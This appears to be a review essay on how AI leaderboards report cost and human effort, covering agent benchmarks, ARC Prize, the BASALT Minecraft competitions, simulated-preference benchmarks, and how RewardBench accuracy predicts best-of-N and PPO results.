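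The warming baseline was about as accurate as the best published design. Of the three published designs, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Across all the agents tested, costs differed by almost two orders of magnitude for similar accuracy. The papers behind the three designs had not reported cost as a main result or compared their agents with baselines like warming. Researchers had therefore credited planning and reflection with gains that might have come from extra attempts.

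Kapoor and colleagues also showed that spending money on a prompt search can make a system cheaper to use. On a question-answering test, they searched for prompts that kept accuracy high with fewer tokens, which cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search only after 1,350 questions.

The paper had no entrants of its own, but other benchmark developers followed its advice. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) cites it as the reason for recording the cost of every task. The survey *AI Agents* (2025) reports that cost measures have begun to appear but are less standardised than accuracy. The paper therefore led to some new columns, but that doesn't show that anyone chose a cheaper agent because of them.

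Many of the same researchers then built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks at a total cost of about $40,000. It plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the entries with the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On a test of using websites, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. In 21 of 36 comparisons, paying for a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy.

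These first results show how much a buyer could save by reading a cost axis, but not how outside entrants respond to one, because the leaderboard's own team chose the models and ran the tests. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the website test because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

### The ARC Prize and its cost axis

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests in which a system has to work out an unfamiliar rule. Critics complained that the original test set no limit on compute. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the cost of OpenAI's o3 at around $200 per task in its efficient mode, and another mode used about 172 times the resources. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now plots score against cost per task, which it calls a key measure of efficiency. It states that it shows only systems that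 cost less than $10,000 to run.

OpenAI was unhappy with its GPT-5.6 model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. Both the score and efficiency improved, but the company presented the changes as an answer to a low score, so there is little reason to think the leaderboard's cost axis prompted them.

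Displaying cost did not stop an expensive result from getting attention. The leaderboard now accepts results from two harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness carries forward notes the model chose to keep, and the Provider Adapter has features like the two OpenAI switched on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in a test that cost $26,000, well above the leaderboard's stated limit. With the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%, the figure OpenAI highlighted, according to an October 2026 report by the news site EconoTimes.

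Other entrants advertise how little they spent. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model learns partly from the examples in the test puzzles, so the final training run and the use of the model are a single process. The 67 cents covers that process but not the earlier versions Vakde built. Vakde cites an interest in learning from few examples and a wish to make experiments faster and cheaper, and both reasons would apply without any leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also has a cost column, and lists a July 2026 entry that scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986.

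The clearest change came in a separate contest on the website Kaggle, where ARC Prize limits how much compute an entry may use. In 2025 the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and cost $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%. The successful teams shared a $150,000 bonus.

The rules of this contest required entrants to keep costs low. Unlike a cost column, a limit excludes expensive entries outright and gives no reward for spending less than the maximum. Prize money and a year of general progress in AI also contributed to the jump. The contest shows that people can do very well within a tight budget when they have to, but not that a cost column would lead them to choose one.

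### Prices, hardware and disclosure

A common objection to cost columns is that prices change. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which could reorder a table even if no model changed. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) answer that someone choosing a product needs to know about such changes. Scientists comparing methods need a more stable measure, such as training compute. The paper also recommends publishing token counts so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices.

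Token counts can't replace prices, however. Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested Claude Opus 4.1 on eight benchmarks and found it on the frontier for three when counting tokens, but for only one when counting dollars. The model used few tokens for its accuracy, but a million output tokens cost $75, compared with $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Hardware differences similarly make it hard to compare training methods by time, because a new processor can do much more in an hour than an old one. Counting arithmetic operations instead would hide unused processor capacity. Coleman and colleagues found that some of the fastest entries used as little as a tenth of the capacity of their processors' specialised circuits.

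Differences in software can also look like differences between methods. In *OR Else* (2026), GRPO took the longest to run of four methods but used less memory than PPO, about 4 GB compared with 5.5 to 6 GB. The paper warns against treating the lower memory use as an advantage of GRPO, because the GRPO program had moved part of the reward model off the GPU and limited responses to 64 tokens, while the limit for PPO was 128. A fair column would need the same hardware, software and response limits for every method, or at least a note of where they differ.

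Companies also keep some relevant facts private. OpenAI doesn't publish how many tokens its reasoning settings allow, and some costs on ARC Prize's leaderboard are estimates based on the prices of other models. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a service without notice, so a cost measured one month may not apply the next.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle for tables of training methods, because contributors do the training themselves and can read the GPU-hours from their own logs. An operator could check the final run by repeating it. The cost of the whole search is much harder to verify, since only the contributor knows how many runs failed. Even a strict cost limit on the submitted entry does not cover that search. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten attempts per team, and the limit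 of 20 cents per task covers only one of them.

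## Human effort

A contributor can read GPU-hours from a log, but few people record how long they spend labelling images, writing rules for one task or watching videos of half-trained agents. This work can raise a score just as more compute can. Reward learning depends heavily on it, because people supply the training signal and, on tasks without a scoring function, also judge the results.

### Feedback, engineering and evaluation

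Feedback is what people give the learning method, such as demonstrations, comparisons and labels. Engineering here means what they build for one task, such as a script that controls the agent's next step. Evaluation is the time they spend judging agents, during development and when ranking finished entries.

Any of the three can make up for a weaker algorithm. In BASALT, the Minecraft competition, for example, the organisers gave entrants a policy trained by behavioural cloning. On the task of building a waterfall, this policy learned to walk up to waterfalls but typically didn't make one. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, suggest this happened because pouring water is a tiny fraction of the actions in the demonstrations.

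A team could get an agent to pour water by using a better algorithm, perhaps one that gives rare actions more weight. It could also record many more demonstrations, write a script that pours the water once the agent has climbed high enough, or train 50 slightly different policies, watch them all and submit the one that happened to pour. Each fix could produce the same score. Someone training a warehouse robot might be able to reuse the better algorithm, but would have to pay for new demonstrations, scripts and viewing time.

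Evaluation by a leaderboard's operator is a separate matter. It doesn't improve any agent, but it determines how far readers can trust the order.

### How BASALT works

The organisers wanted tasks for which nobody could easily write a reward function. They chose four:

- FindCave: explore a plain until you are inside a cave.
- MakeWaterfall: build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a picture of it.
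- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen beside a village house and lure two animals of the same kind into it.
- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

Entrants could use almost any method, including hand-written rules, as long as they did not extract hidden information from the game. The proposal provisionally limited them to about $100 of compute and five hours of human feedback per task. These limits were meant to keep the competition open to small teams, encourage efficient use of feedback, and let the organisers retrain the top entries to check for cheating. The final rules allowed four days of compute and ten hours of live feedback for all four tasks together, half the total feedback in the proposal.

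To score the agents, people watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and picked the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It describes each agent's skill by a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, and updates both after every comparison. Ignoring draws, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

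where β is how much an agent's performance varies from one attempt to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The organisers then rescaled the ratings for each task so that the average entry scored 0, and averaged the four results. A score therefore depends on who else entered, and a 0.7 from one year can't be compared with a 0.7 from another.

Shah and colleagues expected this evaluation to cost about $100 per submission, too much to repeat throughout the competition, so they relied on entrants and volunteers to compare agents for a public leaderboard during the competition. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the leaderboard did not get enough comparisons and that the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's.

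### Three winners in 2021

The top three teams finished close together, well ahead of the other seven. These are their normalised scores, with the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline:

| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
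| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

*Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes the method used by team KAIROS. The team first tried behavioural cloning, which performed poorly, and GAIL, which needed too much compute. It then labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations with categories such as "inside a cave" or "at the top of a mountain", and trained a classifier on them. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to decide what the agent should do next. The agent learned navigation from the demonstrations, but a person coded the action sequences for most other steps, such as building the pen.

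Obsidian used no extra labels. It trained agents with IQ-Learn, an imitation algorithm, on the supplied demonstrations, and took much the same approach to every task. The team still simplified the available actions and adjusted the model size and training time for each task.

NotYourRL tried to train a reward model from comparisons. The team was short of time, so it replaced human judges with three rules: prefer a human's clip to the agent's, the agent's clip to a random policy's, and a later clip to an earlier one. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a policy trained by imitation alone.

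The table shows that KAIROS beat obsidian by 0.06, but not that one team labelled 81,888 images and the other none. At one second per image, that labelling would take almost 23 hours. It didn't count towards the ten-hour limit, which applied to live feedback during training. None of the top teams used such feedback.

The lead was fragile. TrueSkill's uncertainty for one submission was typically around 0.7, which allows an error of up to 0.35 in a four-task average, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a second evaluation might have reordered the top three. KAIROS also owed its place to one task, the waterfall, without which it would have averaged −0.05 and come fourth. The organisers had hoped that counting all four tasks would discourage task-specific coding, but one very large win offset three ordinary results.

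### Separating the scripts from the learning

Goecks and colleagues also tried to find out which part of their agent mattered. Seven people made 268 comparisons between the full agent, a version with hand-written navigation, a policy trained only by behavioural cloning, and human players. Averaged over the four tasks, the ratings for task completion were 25.5 for the full agent, 24.2 for the hand-written navigation version, 20.3 for cloning and 32.6 for the humans.

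With TrueSkill's usual β of about 4.2, the full agent would beat the version with hand-written navigation in roughly 58% of decisive comparisons, and it would beat cloning in 79%. So learned navigation added little, and most of the gain over cloning came from the rest of the system. The difference between the ratings of the full agent and the hand-written navigation version is smaller than the uncertainty in either rating.

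The benefit did not necessarily come from the scripts. The paper calls the version with hand-written navigation "Engineered", but that version also used the classifier and therefore all 81,888 labels. No agent in the experiment had the scripts without the labels, so the results can't separate the value of engineering from the value of feedback. The benefit also varied by task. On the waterfall task, the full agent scored 26.5, compared with 15.2 for cloning and 24.4 for the human players. On the cave task, all three artificial agents scored within a point of each other.

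The organisers judged the 2021 competition a success because the winners used very different methods and each did best on a different task. They were less happy with participation, as only about five teams did more than modify or extend the baseline. They suspected that one reason was the lack of a reward function, which made it hard for entrants to know whether a change had helped. A team with more time to watch videos would have had an advantage here too.

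### The 2022 competition

For the second competition, the organisers wanted teams to adapt a pre-trained model using human feedback. Entrants could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft largely from online videos. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that a mixture of learning and scripts won again.

The winning team, GoUp, divided each task into a part it could script and a part that needed machine learning. It used VPT to move the agent, and trained image classifiers and detectors on about 25,750 labelled images to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts did most of the rest, including building the house from coded routines for pillars, walls and doors. GoUp scored 1.11 on the house task, and no other team scored above 0.04. On the cave task, which involves no building, GoUp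 lost to UniTeam, whose agent searched the demonstrations for similar situations and copied the human's actions.

KAIROS, the previous winner, abandoned its scripts and combined IQ-Learn with a reward model trained on human comparisons. It scored −0.36. KABasalt, another team that pursued preference learning, scored −0.38, and the cloning baseline scored −0.32. These results are weak evidence against preference learning, since the differences from the baseline are small and KABasalt had to solve many software problems to make reinforcement learning work with VPT. But they show that a team could score lower on this leaderboard by following the organisers' aims.

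Milani and colleagues acknowledge that entrants can usually find a way to place high without meaningfully following a competition's intent. Strict rules could prevent this, but organisers would then have to enforce the line between allowed and forbidden methods. BASALT's organisers instead permitted everything and let advisers award separate research prizes, which went to UniTeam, KABasalt and KAIROS. They recommended more varied baselines for future competitions, to give entrants working examples of the methods the competition was meant to encourage.

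The prizes rewarded something the score missed, and KAIROS's change of method shows that a team may give up a winning approach for research reasons. However, advisers had to read each description and watch the agent to award the prizes. Someone who saw only the ranking would have learned that GoUp's approach was best by a wide margin.

### A table with sentiment but no hours

The organisers later turned the competition into a permanent benchmark. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published the demonstrations, the human comparisons and code for testing new agents against 17 existing ones. Their main table lists six of these, with a TrueSkill score and the sentiment of the raters' written explanations, as classified by a program. The percentages below come from a more detailed version in the appendix:

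| Agent | TrueSkill | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 2.43 | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Second human | 2.17 | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 74% | 8% | 19% |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Random | −1.35 | 63% | 8% | 28% |

The sentiment columns add little information. Comments on comparisons involving the random agent, which presses keys at random, may be praising its opponent, which helps explain why 63% of its comments are positive. Sentiment distinguished the humans from the machines, but no two machines differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, not even GoUp and the random agent.

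The leaderboard has no column for labels, feedback hours or engineering hours. The benchmark's rules do restrict some kinds of engineering. Milani and colleagues note that earlier researchers often "solved" a diamond-mining task in Minecraft by giving the agent hidden game data, restricting its actions or simplifying the game. BEDD therefore requires agents to work from the screen image alone, and allows simplified actions only if every method in a comparison has them. These rules don't limit the number of labels a team can use.

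The paper gives much more precise figures for evaluation. Sixty-five people spent 273 hours on the 3,049 comparisons, or a little over five minutes on each. The organisers allowed 15 minutes per comparison and paid $3.75, intending a wage of $15 an hour, but the raters worked faster than planned and earned about $44 an hour. The organisers spent $14,849 in total, which is about $4.87 per usable comparison and $870 per agent. The cost per agent is almost nine times the 2021 estimate of $100 per submission, although the raters also answered several detailed questions each time.

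The organisers budgeted $10,000 for contractors to record demonstrations at $20 an hour, and the dataset contains 361 hours of play. Judging the agents cost more than the budget for the data that trained many of them. Halving the uncertainty in the rankings would take roughly four times as many comparisons, or about $59,000 at the same price per comparison.

These prices date from 2022 and early 2023. The gap between $15 and $44 an hour shows why dollars alone are a poor measure of labour. The same 273 hours would have cost about a third as much if the organisers had estimated the time correctly.

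### Shah's case against disclosure

In a 2021 online discussion of BASALT, Rohin Shah said the benchmark would probably not require researchers to disclose how much task-specific feedback or data they had used. He expected almost all papers in the near future to use only task-specific feedback, so he thought requiring disclosure was not worth the trouble. He said readers should still be able to infer the amount, because a paper is supposed to contain enough detail to reproduce the work, but he conceded that looking it up in a table would be simpler.

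The winners support this argument for label counts. KAIROS's paper gives its image count, and an appendix to the 2022 retrospective gives GoUp's. Anyone about to spend months on one of these methods would presumably read that far. Disclosure would also have been awkward to standardise, since one team counts images, another comparisons and another hours. The organisers couldn't have checked any of these figures.

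Engineering effort is harder to infer. Published code contains the scripts that worked, but it leaves out the ones the team abandoned and doesn't record how many weeks the team spent on both. Many leaderboard entries also have no detailed description. For example, BEDD's comparisons include 13 competition teams, but the 2022 retrospective describes the methods of only five.

Shah's expectation about task-specific feedback also went out of date quickly. A year later, the competition gave every 2022 team access to VPT, whose training data went far beyond the four tasks. This didn't give any team an unfair advantage, but anyone comparing a 2021 method with a 2022 one would need to account for it.

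The 2021 proposal already required teams that used live feedback to state how much human labour their training needed, so that the organisers could hire people to provide it. Asking every team for its total number of labels would have been a partial disclosure that took little extra work.

In the same discussion, Shah also argued that hand-coded solutions were not a worry because scripts would not solve the tasks without a great deal of work, and a research paper built on special-case rules would be embarrassing. He was largely right about the first point, since even GoUp remained far below the human players. But scripts only had to beat the other entries to win. Goecks and colleagues also showed no embarrassment about using them, and presented the combination of scripts and learning as their paper's main contribution.

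Leaving out the data is therefore reasonable if readers consult the papers. It is much harder to justify when people choose a method from the table, and hardest to justify for engineering hours, which the papers seldom include either.

### Fixed budgets of simulated answers

Another way to account for feedback is to give every method the same amount. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared methods that learn from preferences, using two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Each method was limited to a fixed number of questions about which of two short clips was better. That number ranged from 500 to 2,000 for the walking tasks and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the arm tasks.

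On the walking tasks, the score was

normalised return = return after learning from preferences / return after training on the true reward

so a score of 1 means that learning from answers worked as well as having the reward itself. For the arm, the researchers measured how often it succeeded. A reader can see how performance changes with the number of questions, which BASALT's tables can't show. One method, PEBBLE, beat a PPO-based rival in most settings with the same budget.

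Lee and colleagues considered real human input too slow for testing many algorithms, so they had a program answer the questions by comparing the clips using the simulator's true reward. To make it more realistic, they created versions that answered more randomly when the clips had similar rewards, gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, gave more weight to the end of a clip, skipped poor pairs, or declared a tie. Both methods often did badly when the answers contained errors. Later papers also used these artificial teachers, including *RIME* (2024), which introduced a method designed for noisy preferences.

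The same number of questions can require different amounts of human work. PEBBLE learned best when it asked about pairs of clips on which its reward models were uncertain, and these included more pairs that the simulated teacher rated as equal. The simulated teacher answers such questions instantly, but a person might have to watch both clips several times. Human answers also need checking. The BASALT organisers had to write a test to find raters who knew Minecraft, and then discarded 417 of their 3,466 responses (12%).

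The budget also leaves out the questions asked during tuning. For the PPO-based method on the robot arm, Lee and colleagues chose from four intervals between feedback sessions and five session sizes. Trying all 20 combinations with 10,000 questions each would take 200,000 answers. If a person needed ten seconds per answer, the reported run would take about 28 hours and the whole search about 556. This extra work is separate from any advantage gained by using the true reward to choose settings.

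### Labels written by a program or an AI

Simulated answers also require a reward function. A standard robot task comes with one, but for a new task, someone has to write one, and that may be the hardest part of the work.

An AI judge can label clips or answers without a reward function, which makes it useful for tasks like those in BASALT. A column for human labels would then show zero, but people would still have to write the judge's instructions, revise them when its labels didn't fit the task, and compare a sample of its labels with their own. Checking 500 comparisons at the pace of BEDD's raters would take about 45 hours. NotYourRL's reward model learned the automatic labels well but still didn't help the agent, which suggests that such checks are necessary.

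Milani and colleagues propose automated judges for quick feedback during development, but require people to carry out the final evaluation. This would save much labour while a team is improving its agent. It would also make the remaining human hours harder to see, because the team would mostly be building and correcting the judge, and a count of labels wouldn't include that engineering work.

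## What accuracy on a reward-model leaderboard predicts

Judging Minecraft agents by hand cost BASALT's organisers almost $15,000. Testing a reward model is far cheaper, because a leaderboard's operators can reuse the same labelled answers for every entry. Running RewardBench 2 on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes.

The developers who read these tables mostly want a reward model that will improve a policy's answers. How well accuracy predicts that improvement depends heavily on how they use the reward model.

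### Six columns and an average

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the best-known reward-model leaderboard. Its items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Each item pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder by adding two more rejected answers to most items. The reward model now has to score the chosen answer above all three others:

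accuracy = share of prompts where r(x, chosen) > highest r(x, rejected)

Random guessing gives 25%. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right would pass only about 73% of these items (0.9³) if its errors were independent, because each item requires three correct comparisons. Leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the first version, partly for this reason and partly because the prompts are harder.

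The results fill six columns:

| Column | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | an accurate answer over ones with errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | an answer that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | a correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | an appropriate response to a risky request, often a refusal |
| Focus | 495 | an answer to the question asked |
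| Ties | 102 | any correct answer over any incorrect one |

Ties has its own scoring rule. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score red and green above brown, but give red and green similar scores. The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

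The overall score is the average of the six columns, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Under this weighting, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, scores 79.5, ahead of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by about 84.5 to 80.4. The top entry stays first either way, but five different models lead the six columns.

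Gemini also had a small advantage because Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each general language model and reported the better result.

Other benchmarks have the same problem with averages. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked about 55 models on SuperGLUE, which has eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once. On a set of Atari games, the mean and the median rank the algorithms differently, because a few games with enormous scores dominate the mean. A developer building a maths tutor could reasonably use RewardBench 2's maths score instead of its overall score.

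Leaked or over-used test items are another concern. The first RewardBench reused prompts from existing evaluations, while about 70% of the prompts in the second version are previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues also checked the second version's prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Scores on the two versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues had trained themselves. They take this as a sign that some developers had optimised for the first version. Those developers could have done so by training on similar data or just by picking the model variant that scored best, and the scores don't show which.

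### Choosing one answer out of sixteen

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. The factuality column was the best single predictor, and the maths column predicted maths and coding results especially well. The Focus and Ties columns were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven benchmarks tests those skills directly.

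The close match makes sense, since picking the best of four answers is similar to picking the best of 16. But the match depends on the answers varying in quality. Malik and colleagues also tried using three stronger models to write the answers and found them unsuitable for the experiment, because too many of their 16 answers were already correct. A developer with a strong policy and easy tasks may gain little from a more accurate reward model.

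### Training a policy with PPO

Unlike best-of-N sampling, PPO changes the policy itself. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version of it trained with DPO scored 60.3.

The table lists 14 of the reward models in order of accuracy. It leaves out three that the researchers deliberately spoiled by training them on reversed preferences. "Tulu" and "Skywork" in the second column are preference datasets.

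| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
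| Tulu 8B RL | both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

Across these 14 reward models, accuracy correlates at 0.65 with the best-of-16 results and at −0.72 with the PPO results. A developer who picked the most accurate reward model would have got a policy scoring 54.5, barely better than the one they started with. Picking at random would have given 58.8 on average.

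The negative correlation comes mainly from the Llama and Skywork-only rows. Like the policy, the other nine reward models were built from a Tulu model and trained on at least some Tulu data. Their accuracy ranges from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results all fall between 59.5 and 60.7. Among the eight with accuracy of 55.5 or more, the least accurate produced the best policy. The ninth, at 49.8, also did better than most. The correlation within the nine is about −0.26, but with so few models this is not evidence of a relationship in either direction.

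Accuracy did identify the bad reward models. The three spoiled ones scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, and their policies scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. Adding those three to the nine raises the correlation to 0.88. A high correlation over a wide range of reward models can therefore hide that accuracy is almost no help in choosing among decent ones, which is the choice most leaderboard readers face.

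The reward models in the last six rows share a base model and a dataset but differ in learning rate, number of passes through the data and, apparently, random seed. These differences changed accuracy by as much as ten points, with no visible benefit to the policies. A contributor could therefore move far up the leaderboard by tuning hyperparameters without making the reward model any more useful for PPO.

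Each PPO score comes from the best checkpoint across runs with various hyperparameters, so a team that can do only one run might see larger differences between reward models. However, Ivison and colleagues had also found that reward models with different accuracy led to similar PPO results.

### Sharing a base with the policy

The three Llama-based reward models were the most accurate in the table and the best at picking answers, but they produced the three worst policies. This happened even though they were fairly closely related to the policy. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that used the same tokeniser as the policy, because mixing tokenisers is complicated to implement. Many entries on a public leaderboard would match the policy less closely than these three do.

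Training data mattered too. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data had the right base, but their training prompts differed from those used in PPO, and the policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5.

Nobody has shown exactly why the base model matters so much. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers written by their own base model or its close relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy towards patterns that don't suit it, but the researchers did not test this. When they reran PPO for these reward models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the gap remained.

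The evidence comes from a single starting policy and three Llama-based reward models. An obvious next experiment is to start from a Llama policy and test whether the Llama-based reward models then perform best. If they did, the order of the table would depend on which policy the reader starts from.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the data and training method of a highly ranked reward model to their own base model, rather than simply download the top-ranked model. This is sensible, but it means that the leaderboard ranks finished reward models when many of its readers need ways of making them. Downloading the top-ranked model is still reasonable for best-of-N sampling.

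### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Accuracy measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, not how much higher. Best-of-N sampling also ignores the size of the gap, but PPO does not. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that this difference can make even a perfectly accurate reward model a poor choice for training.

The quantity they study is reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for answers that the policy is likely to write:

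variance = average of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

Here r̄ is the policy's average reward on prompt x, and the average runs over answers y sampled from the policy.

A hypothetical policy writes three kinds of answer equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models, Flat and Steep, score its answers from −1 to 1.

| Answer | How often | True reward | Flat | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | almost never | −1 | −1 | −1 |
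| Weak | 1/3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Flat ranks all six pairs of answers correctly, for an accuracy of 100%. Steep scores the weak answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83%. But the variance is about 0.00007 for Flat and 0.17 for Steep.

In a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, training changes each number at the rate

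(probability of the answer) × (its reward − r̄)

With Flat, the good answer gets a push of 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003. With Steep, it gets 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17. When all three answers are counted, the policy's true reward initially rises 25 times as fast with Steep, despite the mistake.

Best-of-N sampling reverses the result. If the policy writes two answers and the reward model picks one, the average true reward is 0.72 with Flat and 0.61 with Steep, compared with 0.50 for a single answer. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

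Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by 100. Stretching Flat's scores therefore wouldn't change the comparison. Flat's scores already span the whole scale, but nearly all of that range separates gibberish from everything else. Flat would get full marks on a leaderboard item that contrasts gibberish with a decent answer, even though training this policy never requires that distinction.

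For real language models, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as 1/variance^(1/3). If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times longer.

They also tested the idea on a 2.8B language model. Human judgement was too expensive, so a strong reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others, and training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. Even ArmoRM's original scores, with a variance of 0.26, were a worse training signal than one of the imperfect reward models for about the first two passes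 through the data.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. An average of accuracy and variance had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to make accuracy fail as a predictor, so the negative correlation should not be taken as typical, as they acknowledge.

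High variance isn't enough either. A second experiment used four public reward models that scored from 65.4 to 90.9 on the first RewardBench. The lowest-scoring one had the highest variance for every policy tested. Training on it raised its own reward the most, but the true reward did not rise to match, because too many of the model's judgements were wrong. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the policy has more time to exploit the reward model's errors.

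The best of the four also changed from one policy to another. Variance depends on which answers a policy tends to write, so a leaderboard can't give one number that applies to every reader's policy. Accuracy is easy to display partly because calculating it doesn't involve the policy.

### Mistakes that don't hurt

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out that giving an answer the wrong score does little damage if the policy almost never writes that answer, or if the score is still below the policy's average. In both cases, training is unlikely to make the answer more common.

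Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer 30% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the true rewards are 0.8, 1 and −1. By the formula above, training pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer about 26 times as strongly as toward the excellent one, because the mediocre answer is more common. The policy can then get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would score lower on accuracy, but it would prevent this and make the excellent answer more likely from the start.

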